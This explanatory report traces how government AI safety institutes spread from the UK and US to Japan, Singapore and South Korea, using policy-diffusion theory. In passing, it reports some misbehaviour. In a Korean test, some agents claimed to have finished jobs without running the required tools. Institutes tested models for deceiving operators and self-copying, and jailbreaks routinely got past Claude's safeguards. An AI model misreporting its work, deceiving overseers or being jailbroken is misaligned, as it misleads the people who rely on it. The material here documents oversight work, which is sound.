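# The worldwide spread of government AI safety institutes

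## What these institutes do and why policies spread between countries

An AI safety institute is a government-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models, researches the risks they pose and advises the government on them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. By early 2025 Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, the European Union, France and India had set up or announced similar bodies, and Australia followed. Some institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names, but the general term still covers them.

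Several explanations could account for so many governments creating similar bodies within about fifteen months. Governments may have copied countries they look up to in technology policy. They may have seen evidence that the first institutes worked, or agreed at international summits to create similar ones. Or each may have reacted on its own to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and would have acted whatever the others did. Political scientists have long studied how policies such as privatisation, tax reform and smoking bans spread, and their work supplies most of the tools for testing these explanations.

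### What an institute does

The institutes concentrate on frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. As each new generation replaces the last at the frontier, the institutes have to test the new models and update their tests. *AI Safety Institutes*, a guest post on the OECD's AI policy site written after the Seoul summit of May 2024, warned that current evaluations might not work on future systems.

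Testing, or evaluation, means setting a model tasks and recording what it can do and how it behaves. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes evaluations as central to the early institutes' work and names cyber, chemical and biological misuse among the risks they examine. In a cyber test, for instance, testers might give a model software with a known flaw and see whether it finds the flaw, and with how much help. A low score does not rule out the ability, since the same model may do better once someone connects it to other tools.

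In pre-release testing, an outside body examines a model before its developer makes it public. How much the testers can learn depends on what the developer lets them see. With black-box access, they send requests and read the replies, much as a customer would. White-box access also shows them the model's internal workings. What they learn also depends on whether they get the model before or after tuning, the later training that, among other things, teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. Testers who see only the tuned version learn more about its refusals than about what it could do without them.

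Unlike regulators, the early institutes cannot compel companies to act. IAPS lists the absence of regulatory powers among the defining features of the British, American and Japanese bodies. The EU's AI Office is an exception, because it does an institute's work and can also demand information and impose sanctions under the EU's AI Act. Institutes are harder to distinguish from standards bodies. Standards bodies write agreed procedures for whole industries, usually without testing one company's product for a government, but institutes also write guidelines and protocols, and IAPS reports complaints that they duplicate the work of existing bodies. University laboratories can study the same models and publish on the same risks, but some tests involve national security, and *AI Safety Institutes* points out that only government bodies with authority to handle sensitive information may run them.

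IAPS lists cooperation as one of the institutes' core functions, along with research and standards. Institutes link governments with companies and with other governments, so they have some reason to want counterparts abroad.

### Emulation, learning and coordination

Policy diffusion occurs when one government's choice changes the chance that another makes the same choice. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a symposium on the spread of markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) contrast diffusion with the null hypothesis that each government responds only to its own conditions.

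Emulation means adopting a policy because respected or similar states have adopted it, whatever its results. Simmons and colleagues argue that officials believe they can identify best practice but cannot be sure whether one policy is better than another, so they rely on theory, rhetoric and example. Admired states set the example, expert communities recommend following it, and officials want their country to look like a serious one. *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* (Holzinger and Knill, 2005) adds that governments copy more readily when they are in a hurry, and that copying takes less work than analysis.

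Studies disagree about the timing of imitation. Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, expect it to come fast and fade, because a government that does not soon copy a leader's policy will find another way to resemble the leader. Holzinger and Knill expect the pull to imitate to grow with the number of adopters, which would produce late copies as well as early ones. An institute's design and later behaviour are better evidence of imitation than its timing. A government that mainly wants to resemble others will copy the name and visible form, and may stop there. Simmons and colleagues cite a study of international treaties on welfare rights, which many countries ratified although ratification raised welfare spending only in developed ones. The equivalent for AI safety institutes is symbolic adoption, in which a government creates an institute in name but without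 the staff, money, access or output to do the job.

Learning means adopting or altering a policy because evidence from elsewhere changed beliefs about its effects. Shipan and Volden use childhood accidents to distinguish learning from imitation. A child who avoids a hot burner after seeing someone touch it has learned from the action and its result. A child who follows an older brother off the garage roof is imitating, because the child's attention is on the brother and not on the results of jumping.

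Learning would spread institutes if officials abroad saw the results of one institute's work and revised their estimate of what such a body can achieve. In the strict, Bayesian version, officials assign a probability to each possible effect and update it as data arrive. In looser versions, they notice striking successes or rely on countries they are already in contact with. Officials can draw the wrong lesson in either case. Simmons and colleagues also concede that learning becomes more like emulation as officials take more shortcuts, so a claim of learning needs some evidence that results changed somebody's view.

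Officials can learn at once how another country got an institute approved, but learning what effects it has may take months or years. That lesson then stays relevant. If learning drives the spread, governments should adopt institutes after seeing them succeed elsewhere, and designs should vary as governments keep what worked and drop what did not. A government may also learn that it does not want an institute, and a study that counts only adopters can easily miss this.

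Coordination means adopting a policy as part of a joint arrangement whose value rises when others adopt it too. Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously*, give technology interfaces and accounting rules as examples of policies that are more useful when they match. The same is partly true of AI testing. One institute can use another's results more easily if both run comparable tests, and a government with no technical body can contribute little to a joint exercise. *AI Safety Institutes* describes plans for joint testing and staff exchanges, and suggests that countries might later divide the work by region or subject.

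In coordination, officials of several governments work together. Holzinger and Knill distinguish harmonisation, in which states comply with a legal obligation they have accepted, from transnational problem-solving, in which networks of experts develop a common model that governments then adopt at home. The network of institutes announced at Seoul by ten countries and the EU looks much more like transnational problem-solving. If coordination drove the spread, adoptions should cluster around meetings like the one in Seoul and among the governments that took part. The new institutes should have compatible tests or agreed roles and keep working together. They should also lose part of their purpose if a major partner leaves.

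### The rival explanations

Competition may also explain the spread of institutes, since governments sometimes adopt a policy because they fear losing investment or exports to a rival that already has it. If a government hopes an institute will attract AI companies, it would probably respond more to its economic rivals than to the admired leaders or its summit partners. The usual worry about competition, that governments will race to loosen their rules, applies less to these institutes because they cannot impose rules.

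Coercion requires a stronger party that rewards or punishes, as the International Monetary Fund does when it attaches conditions to loans. Simmons and colleagues argue that anyone claiming coercion must identify the coercer, show that it wanted the policy, and trace how it applied pressure. They also describe a softer form, in which other countries settle on a powerful country's choice because it is the obvious one. This form is hard to distinguish from emulation or coordination.

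Governments may also adopt similar policies because they are responding to a common shock, without copying one another. Braun and Gilardi call this "spurious diffusion", and Holzinger and Knill compare it to people opening umbrellas at the same moment in a rainstorm. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) says that ChatGPT's release set off a "tsunami of policy initiatives" across governments, but it also traces the network of safety institutes to the conference that the UK convened at Bletchley. Both can be true, since a shock may put AI on every government's agenda without determining what each does about it.

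The strict form of the umbrella explanation assumes that governments do not know of each other's choices, which cannot be right for officials who met at summits. A weaker form, in which governments knew of each other's choices but would have acted anyway, is still possible. The main evidence against it is that the institutes are so similar in design. Braun and Gilardi observe that independent governments are unlikely to reach similar solutions unless the problem has some inherently rational answer. Worry about ChatGPT could have led to a licensing office, a research fund or a new duty for the privacy regulator. It is therefore harder to explain why several governments created technical testing bodies with nearly the same name than why they adopted AI policies at all.

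### Whether coordination is diffusion at all

The founding texts disagree about whether coordinated or coerced adoption counts as diffusion. Elkins and Simmons (2005), in *On Waves, Clusters, and Diffusion*, reserve the term for "uncoordinated interdependence". *Innovation Choices and Diffusion Patterns* summarises their scheme as treating coordinated action, whether cooperative or coerced, as a separate source of clustered decisions. Busch and Jörgens (2005), in *The international sources of policy convergence*, also separate diffusion from harmonisation and imposition. Braun and Gilardi, however, count "cooperative interdependence" as a diffusion mechanism. They have doubts about coercion because it works from the top down and so, strictly speaking, falls outside a definition based on horizontal ties between governments. Simmons and colleagues include coercion among their four mechanisms,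 yet still call diffusion characteristically uncoordinated.

Some of this disagreement comes from two uses of the word "coordination". In Braun and Gilardi's account, each government still decides for itself, but a policy becomes more useful when other governments adopt a matching one. A country that founds an institute because it now has partners worth working with fits this account, and even stricter definitions of diffusion could include it. The dispute is over countries that pledged an institute in a joint summit agreement.

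How diffusion is defined can reverse a study's main conclusion. If the definition excludes coordination, proof that summits produced the institutes is also proof that diffusion did not. The causal question is the same under either definition, and it is safer to treat coordination as an explanation in its own right and test it alongside emulation and learning.

### Galton's problem

When the anthropologist Edward Tylor compared customs across many tribes, the Victorian statistician Francis Galton objected that some tribes might have taken a custom from a common source, which would make them duplicates of one original. Gilardi gives the modern version of this objection in *Transnational diffusion*, which is that the units in comparative studies are seldom independent. If ten countries have AI safety institutes, each might have decided separately to create one, or eight might have copied the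 other two.

Even if the decisions clearly depend on one another, the dates do not show how. Braun and Gilardi's model of policy change makes the reason visible. A government compares its existing policy with a new one. Each has an effectiveness between 0 and 1 (m for the old, n for the new) and a payoff to the decision makers in votes and policy goals (U_old and U_new). Change costs C and succeeds with probability p; if the attempt fails, the old policy stays. The government therefore acts when p × n × U_new + (1 − p) × m × U_old − C is greater than m × U_old, which simplifies to:

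n × U_new − m × U_old > C / p

In an invented example, m is 0.5, U_old is 4, n is 0.4, U_new is 6, C is 0.3 and p is 0.6. The left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.5, so the government does nothing. Any of three changes would raise the left side to 1.0 and lead the government to adopt. Good results abroad might persuade it that an institute would be more effective, raising n to 0.5. It might learn nothing about results but gain prestige from having what its peers have, raising U_new to 7.5. Or ChatGPT might make existing arrangements look inadequate, lowering m to 0.35. Coordination could also raise n, since an institute with partners can do more. An observer who knows only the date of adoption can't tell which of these changes caused it.

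Researchers can partly overcome this problem when they have many cases. Shipan and Volden tracked three kinds of antismoking law in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000. They measured learning by the share of a state's population already living under local restrictions, imitation by whether the nearest larger city had acted, and competition by the relative size of nearby cities without the law. They found evidence of all three, and of coercion by state governments. The effect of imitation was the shortest-lived.

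Shipan and Volden's design does not transfer well to AI safety institutes, partly because there are only a dozen or so. Their learning measure also counts opportunities to learn, which they defend by pointing out that antismoking laws proved successful and that cities rarely repealed them. New testing bodies had no such record when other governments began setting up their own. A growing count of institutes is therefore poor evidence of learning. An assessment has to rely mainly on how governments decided, what they built and what they did with it afterwards.

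| Explanation | When governments adopt | What they build | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | After a respected or similar state acts, often before results exist | The same name and visible form, with little local fitting | Thin work in some cases; new labels follow the leader's |
| Learning | After results become available | A version that keeps what worked elsewhere | Revision or closure as evidence arrives |
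| Coordination | Around summits and joint commitments, among participants | Compatible tests or agreed roles | Continuing joint work, weaker if a major partner leaves |
| Common shock | After the shock, whoever else has acted | Varied bodies that follow local institutions | Changes that follow domestic events |
| Competition | After economic rivals act | Terms that appeal to companies and investors | Changes that track rivals' offers |
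| Coercion | After a threat, demand or reward | What the stronger party asked for | Decline once the pressure ends |

More than one row may apply to the same country, and some observations distinguish between the explanations better than others. A founding document that cites another institute's results and changes the design because of them would be hard to explain by emulation alone. A government that built an institute without joining the summits would be evidence against coordination, as would one that joined and signed but didn't build an institute.

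## The first two institutes, in the UK and the US

The UK institute grew out of a plan to help Britain build and use AI. In a press release of 24 April 2023, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers announced a Foundation Model Taskforce modelled on the country's COVID-19 vaccine unit. Foundation models are AI systems trained on huge amounts of data for many uses, like the ones behind ChatGPT. The government planned to spend the £100 million on infrastructure for these models and on AI for public services. Ministers also wanted the taskforce to set an example on safety, but much of their case for safety was that people and businesses would not adopt AI they didn't trust.

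The emphasis shifted to safety within weeks. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May and surprised them by asking about the dangers of their products. Each agreed to let the taskforce test new models before release. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, took over as chair. TIME's *Ian Hogarth* reports that he wanted to do safety research inside government that only companies could do at the time. In September ministers told the UK Parliament that they had renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce.

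On 26 October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) promised to set up "the world's first AI Safety Institute". He argued that companies should not be "marking their own homework" and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. The UK was due to host an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park the following week.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 four days after the speech. The order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave much of the work on AI safety to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines for developers, start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities and set out procedures for red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The passages that assign these tasks do not mention an institute.

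Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the US institute at Bletchley on 1 November, the first day of the summit, and Vice President Kamala Harris also announced it in a speech elsewhere. Neither institute had been set up yet. The US Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) said that NIST "will establish" the US institute, and the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) called the UK one "planned". The taskforce became the UK institute on 2 November. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee, dates the UK institute's announcement to 26 October and the publication of its functions to 2 November.

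Which institute came first depends on the event used to date them. The US announced its launch at Bletchley one day before the UK did, but the UK had publicly promised an institute six days before the US and had a working team months earlier. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* cites four months already spent building a team that could test frontier models. The US had no such team. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, which named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director, still said that the institute "will be established".

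### Copying, parallel plans or an agreed date

The best evidence on whether the Americans copied the British comes from two unnamed officials quoted in Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023). The British official said that the US had told Britain of its plans months earlier, and that the announcement was timed to coincide with the summit. The American official said that the administration had worked very closely with the UK on the summit and the policy announcements. Both had a motive for saying so, since their governments wanted to play down any rivalry. Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, had called the American timing "insensitive" because it interfered with Sunak's attempt to show Britain in the lead.

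The official documents support part of this account. On 1 November, the US Department of Commerce promised to work with the UK institute. The next day, a British press release announced that the two institutes had agreed a partnership and included a statement from Raimondo about working "in lockstep". These documents show that officials were in touch in the last days before the summit, but they don't show months of planning.

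The executive order did not mention an institute. The administration may have decided late, perhaps even after Sunak's speech, to put NIST's new tasks into one, or it may have decided long before and saved the news for Harris and Raimondo to announce in Britain. Either way, the tasks built on a risk management framework that NIST had already published, so the US would probably have had some kind of testing programme without a British example. If the US borrowed an idea from the UK, it was most likely that of giving this work to a named institute.

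If the British official was right, the US could not have copied the speech of 26 October, but it could still have copied the taskforce, which had been public since April. The US could also have influenced the UK. If the British government knew of American plans for an institute, it had a reason to make its temporary taskforce permanent and to announce this first.

Dated internal papers would settle much of this. An early Commerce Department draft would point to copying if it cited the British taskforce, and to parallel planning if it was written before any contact with London. Papers would show coordination only if they contained more than an agreed date, such as a plan to divide the work between the two institutes. On the public evidence, parallel plans with an agreed date seem most likely, but that judgement depends heavily on one anonymous official.

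### A testing team and a standards office

The institute's founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission to "minimise surprise" from sudden advances in AI. The institute would test advanced systems, carry out basic safety research and pass information between governments, companies, researchers and the public. The first tests would cover a model's usefulness to attackers, its harms to society, such as bias and manipulation, and the strength of its safeguards. They would also check whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself or do other things that could lead to a loss of human control.

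The taskforce's researchers became the institute's first staff. The taskforce's other work, on AI in public services and on national capability, stayed with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The institute therefore inherited the part of the taskforce that had received the least attention in April. The government promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. It also gave the institute priority use of new national supercomputers. In a later progress update, the institute described its vision of "a startup inside the government" and announced an office in San Francisco, close to the companies whose models it tested and whose staff it hoped to hire.

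The US institute was also meant to run tests, but its plan relied more on standards and outside organisations. The White House wanted it to turn NIST's risk framework into guidelines, tools and benchmarks. It was also supposed to write technical guidance for regulators on subjects such as watermarking AI-generated content, algorithmic discrimination and privacy, most of which have little to do with frontier models specifically. "We can't do it alone, the private sector must step up," Raimondo told the summit, as quoted in Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*. The day after the announcement, NIST (2023) invited organisations to join a consortium, which it called a "core element" of the institute. A year later, the US Department of Commerce said the consortium had about 280 members.

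In January 2025 TIME put the UK institute's budget at around ten times the US institute's. The ratio is rough, because TIME's figure for the UK was £100 million, the same sum the government had first announced for a taskforce with much wider aims.

The two governments gave the same name to rather different organisations. NIST has written standards for decades, often with industry, and its institute continued that practice. If the US had only wanted to look like the UK, it would have had little reason to build a consortium of this size. Past practice is a weaker explanation for the institutes' shared focus on testing frontier models, because neither country had an agency that did this before 2023.

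### The agreement of April 2024

Donelan and Raimondo signed a memorandum of understanding between the two institutes on 1 April 2024. The UK government's official summary of its terms, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), starts with the general aim of an "interoperable programme of work", meaning that each institute should be able to use what the other produces.

The first specific clause covers a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods, infrastructure and procedures. It is the most important clause for coordination, which depends on comparable tests.

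The institutes intended to carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, a modest target because it didn't require early access from any company. They also planned to collaborate on technical research and to "explore" staff exchanges, though "explore" committed them to little more than discussing the idea.

The clause on information covers all the institutes' activities, but national law and contracts take precedence over it. An institute could therefore withhold findings from its partner if it had promised a company confidentiality. Both governments also intended to build similar partnerships with other countries and to work with them on international standards for testing.

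The summary is worded entirely as intentions. It sets no deadline, budget or procedure for disputes. Neither institute had to test a model at the other's request, or accept or act on the other's results, and companies took on no duties. In the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024), Donelan told MPs that the agreement would help the institutes follow through on commitments made at Bletchley. The agreement came too late to explain why either government founded its institute, though both may have expected such a partnership from the start.

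### The joint tests of late 2024

The institutes shared results before they tested models together. The UK institute tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in June 2024, and shared its results with the US institute. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Anthropic's account of this. The post infers that the testers had very little deeper access, since Anthropic mentioned none, and warns that testers with so little access could miss dangerous abilities that users would later find.

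The UK and US institutes ran their first joint pre-release test on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, and their second on OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. Both tests covered biology, cyber attacks, and software and AI development, and the Claude test also covered safeguards. The testing was joint only in a limited sense, since each institute ran its own tests and the two compared methods and discussed how to interpret the results.

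In many of the tests the model worked as an agent, taking a series of steps towards a goal. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the two institutes' technical report on Claude, describes the procedure. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model proposed a command, and the software ran it on an isolated virtual computer and included the output in the next request. This repeated until the model succeeded or ran out of steps. Staff first tested the set-up on practice tasks and fixed faults in the prompts and environments, so that a low score would not just reflect those faults.

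The scores in the table come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. "Best rival" means the highest-scoring older model that the institutes tested for comparison. On the UK institute's scale, an apprentice has one to three years of professional experience in cybersecurity.

| Test | Upgraded Claude | Best rival | o1 | Best rival |
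|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: apprentice-level cyber tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models (100% = best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Many of these differences are too small to mean much. On the 40 American cyber challenges, a score of 32.5% means 13 solved and 35% means 14. The o1 score of 45% means 18 solved, with a standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55 / 39), or about 8 percentage points. The list of challenges solved is better evidence of a real advance, because o1 solved every challenge that any rival had solved, plus three in cryptography that none had. In their technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten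 attempts.

The British cyber scores are less steady. The upgraded Claude, which beat o1 with 46%, had scored 36% in the November report. The institutes tested an unreleased version the first time and the public one the second time, and they may also have changed the agent or the scoring. The ten-point shift is larger than most of the gaps in the table. The o1 report is also inconsistent about o1's own score, giving 46% in the overview and 36% in the results. NIST's summary has 36%.

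Only the US institute published its findings on biology. Claude scored below human experts in nearly every category of multiple-choice questions about laboratory research. Once the testers gave Claude bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Tools also raised o1's scores.

The clearest results were about Claude's safeguards. Both institutes tested them with jailbreaks, inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The US institute used publicly known jailbreaks and got past the safeguards in most cases. The UK institute added some of its own and got past them routinely. NIST noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems.

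The early version of o1 that OpenAI supplied often made mistakes when using tools, so the testers had to write workarounds. It also lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release. In both reports, the institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a verdict on whether a model was safe or ready for release. The companies saw initial findings before release, but the institutes published their reports four weeks after Claude launched and 13 days after o1 did.

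These exercises went further than the April agreement required, since both models were still unreleased. The institutes also shared some methods. The US institute ran its cyber challenges on Inspect, a testing program that the UK institute had made freely available in May 2024. But each institute kept to its own tasks, and the UK institute did not share its biology results.

### Testing by permission

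All of this depended on the companies' consent. When Sunak announced in June 2023 that the companies had promised "early or priority access", his officials did not yet know what that meant. According to TIME, they asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and a company's most valuable secret. The companies refused, partly because other governments might then ask for the same. The officials dropped the request after finding that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and privately admitted that asking had been a mistake.

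That left the tests running on the companies' own computers. Some researchers worried that a company could watch the tests and adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour. Under the compromise, the companies would keep no logs of the institute's tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves.

In the founding paper, the UK government acknowledged that the institute's research depended on access to frontier systems, but undertook only to "seek" for the institute the same commitments the companies had made to the taskforce. The institute would not declare any system safe and would not be responsible for decisions to release one.

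The US institute signed its own agreements on early access with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, nine months after its announcement and about two months before the upgraded Claude came out. Biden's executive order did require companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report their plans, security measures and the results of their own red-teaming to the federal government. But that requirement gave NIST no right to run tests itself, and according to a note in the U.S. Code it ended when the order was revoked on 20 January 2025.

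Sunak defended the voluntary route by arguing that a government cannot write sensible laws for a technology it does not yet understand. The UK had promises of access within weeks of announcing its taskforce, whereas a law would have taken far longer. But the voluntary route meant officials had to stay on good terms with the companies they were examining. TIME found that the UK institute often did not disclose its results, or whether companies had acted on them. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute still had no regulatory power in May 2026 and received no information about how the top models were trained.

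Other governments could copy the institutes' name and plans and download the UK's testing software, but they had to secure their own access to the companies' models. The companies had already shown in the argument over model weights that they worried about setting precedents. Later institutes therefore had a practical reason to work with the British and American institutes, which already had access.

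## Institutes inside existing agencies in Japan, Singapore and South Korea

Japan, Singapore and South Korea all put their institutes inside existing organisations. The US had done the same with NIST, but NIST had already published guidance on AI risk. Japan chose an IT promotion agency, Singapore a university research centre and South Korea an electronics laboratory, and each had a much wider job than testing frontier models.

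Placing an institute inside an existing agency saves a government much of the work of founding a new body. The agency already exists in law, so it can immediately hire people, sign contracts and hold money, and ministers can usually give it a new task without a new act of parliament. But the institute also takes on the agency's pay rules, supervisors and habits.

| | Japan | Singapore | South Korea |
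|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 14 February 2024 | 22 May 2024 | 27 November 2024 |
| Host | IPA, an IT promotion agency | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | ETRI, a state research institute |
| Host's earlier work | Digital skills, software, data and security | Research and training in trust technologies | Electronics and telecommunications research |
| Government side | Cabinet Office, with about a dozen ministries and agencies | IMDA, the infocomm and media authority | Ministry of Science and ICT |
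| Legal basis | Joint decision of ministries; a 2025 act led to new tasks | Designation by IMDA | Opened as part of ETRI; AI Basic Act since January 2026 |

### Japan's shared secretariat

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the Japanese institute in late 2023 and planned to open it in January 2024. Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024* lists its intended functions as helping to develop software for assessing AI risks, accrediting AI companies and taking part in international work with the US and the UK. The institute now lists three roles, none of which is accreditation: supporting the government with research and standards, acting as a national hub for AI safety and helping to build an international consensus.

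The institute opened on 14 February. In the launch notice, which appears in the EU-Japan Centre's *Launch of AI Safety Institute*, the economy ministry cited "growing international interest in AI safety". In its slides, the institute instead attributes its origin to the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 talks on AI that Japan led in 2023 (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026). Those talks may explain why Japan wanted a say in AI policy, but not why it chose an institute with this name. That choice more likely came from the British and American announcements of their institutes, which were only weeks old when Kishida spoke.

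Ten ministries and agencies and five government-affiliated organisations jointly founded the Japan AI Safety Institute, according to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025). The founders included the defence and foreign ministries and the National Police Agency, and the health, agriculture and transport ministries have since joined. A council led by the Cabinet Office sets government policy on AI safety. A steering committee under the institute's director oversees the institute's projects and reports to the council.

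The secretariat does the institute's daily work inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which answers to the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. *Data related activities in AISI and IPA* (Hiramoto, 2025) describes the IPA as a government-funded organisation with more than 600 specialists. The IPA also sets Japan's standards for digital skills. By July 2026 the institute's slides had begun to call the IPA the Innovation Platform Agency, which has the same initials.

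The executive director of the Japan AI Safety Institute told a conference that its first five teams had formed within the IPA's Digital Infrastructure Center (Murakami, 2024). Kenji Hiramoto, who ran the Center, was also the institute's secretary general (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2024).

Japan had no general law on AI until June 2025, so the institute began as an arrangement among ministries. The new law promotes AI research and use. The Cabinet adopted a plan under the law in December 2025 that called for technical evaluation of AI models and for roughly doubling the institute's staff immediately. The institute also expects to give technical support to government investigations under the law, such as those into deepfakes and copyright infringement.

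### Singapore's new title for an old centre

Singapore's communications minister launched the Digital Trust Centre in June 2022, 17 months before the Bletchley summit. According to IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022), the centre's job is to lead the country's research on trust technologies, which are roughly tools for protecting data and checking that digital systems are reliable. Nanyang Technological University hosts the centre, and IMDA and the National Research Foundation fund it with a S$50 million grant that began in October 2022. The centre's *About Us* page lists its aims as helping industry to digitalise, training a core of specialists and strengthening Singapore's reputation as a trusted hub.

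IMDA made the centre Singapore's AI safety institute on 22 May 2024, in the week of the Seoul summit. This required no new organisation, and the think tank CFG dates the institute to the centre's launch in 2022 in *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. The centre shares the work with IMDA, and CFG lists three subjects: testing and evaluation, the safe design and deployment of models, and content assurance, which means showing where and how AI-generated material was made. The institute's *About Us* page also lists filling gaps in the global science of AI safety as an aim.

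Observers disagreed at first about how much the designation had changed. In October 2024, IAPS wrote that Singapore had repurposed an existing body along British and American lines, but found too little information to tell whether it now worked like the earlier institutes. CFG was more positive, tracing Singapore's approach back to a model from 2019 and noting that the country had already red-teamed a frontier model, which the EU's AI Office had not. One such exercise is weak evidence of a full testing programme, but it suggests that Singapore started with some relevant experience. IMDA had also launched AI Verify, a framework and set of tools for testing AI systems, in 2022, so some of what looks like borrowing from Britain is older than the British taskforce.

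### South Korea's institute and the AI Basic Act

South Korea co-hosted the Seoul summit and joined the network agreed there, but CFG left it out of its 2024 comparison because the government had not yet announced many details of its plans. The institute opened on 27 November, six months after the summit. It is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), which is under the science ministry. It evaluates AI risks, studies ways to prevent them, advises on policy and handles relations with institutes abroad.

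South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for an AI safety institute under the science minister. The act gave the Korean institute a legal basis more than a year after it opened, but did not make it a regulator. The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, told the news site ZDNet Korea that it neither approves nor stops releases (김, 2026, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"*). The institute provides evidence, and companies and the government decide whether to release a model or restrict what it can do.

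The act also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training, the figure in Biden's executive order, to identify developers with special duties. As of June 2026, no model had triggered these duties, according to the newspaper report *오픈AI, 보안 이어 '안전' 韓과 협력 강화…AI안전연구소와 MOU* (박, 2026). The report also says that officials cannot find out how much computing a developer used without the developer's cooperation.

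The institute tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026. 이 (2026), in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*, reports that the institute at first released only the models' names and the subjects of the tests. An exception was Kanana, a model from the Korean internet company Kakao, which the institute assessed together with a telecoms industry association.

On 15 June 2026 it published its first detailed report, on a joint test with Singapore's institute of whether AI agents leak sensitive data while carrying out ordinary instructions. Some did, using bad judgement about what to look up or pass on, even though nobody was attacking them. Agents that were good at their tasks were not reliably careful with data, and some claimed to have finished a job without having run the tools it required. The report identified the models only by letter. Kim promised to publish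 as much as possible about future tests unless the company concerned refused.

By November the institute had also tested models from a government programme to develop Korean foundation models, and had taken part in checks on AI systems before Kakao and the National Assembly put them to use. According to 이데일리's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026), it had six technical evaluators, and less money and computing power than its counterparts in the UK, the US or Japan.

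Kim plans to open a website in early 2027 where the public can report harm from AI. In November 2026, 80 volunteers began sending in examples of errors and risks, which the institute checks and uses in its research. Kim has also asked the government for a test facility, cut off from outside networks, that Korean companies could share.

### What the hosts supplied and what they cost

The most visible benefit of using an existing agency is speed. Japan opened its institute two weeks after the end of the month Kishida had set, and Singapore's centre already had researchers and a grant when IMDA gave it the new title. CFG thought that institutes built from scratch, especially the British one, were moving faster, though it accepted Singapore as a counterexample. Its categories are loose, however, since it counted Japan as building from scratch even though the Japanese secretariat grew inside one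 of the IPA's centres, under that centre's director.

Japan has described the drawbacks of placing an institute inside existing agencies most openly. In its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the Japan AI Safety Institute blamed its hiring difficulties partly on civil service rules that limit what it can offer recruits. It also called itself a "virtual organization" whose members follow different rules on handling information, and said its many layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. It had made the same complaints a year earlier. Both times it had about 30 staff, including part-timers.

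Japan's institute compared its structure with the arrangement in Britain, where one ministry contains the institute and makes both policy and technical decisions. In Japan, the Cabinet Office and ministries make the policy decisions, while the institute makes the technical ones. A dozen departments have seats on the Japanese institute's council, which gives each a reason to use the institute's work but also a say in what it does.

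Secondments from companies partly solve the pay problem. Murakami has remained a senior executive at the insurance group Sompo while running the institute. An insurer uses AI but doesn't build frontier models, so her conflict of interest is milder than that of someone on loan from an AI developer. Her dual role is still unusual for the head of a national testing body.

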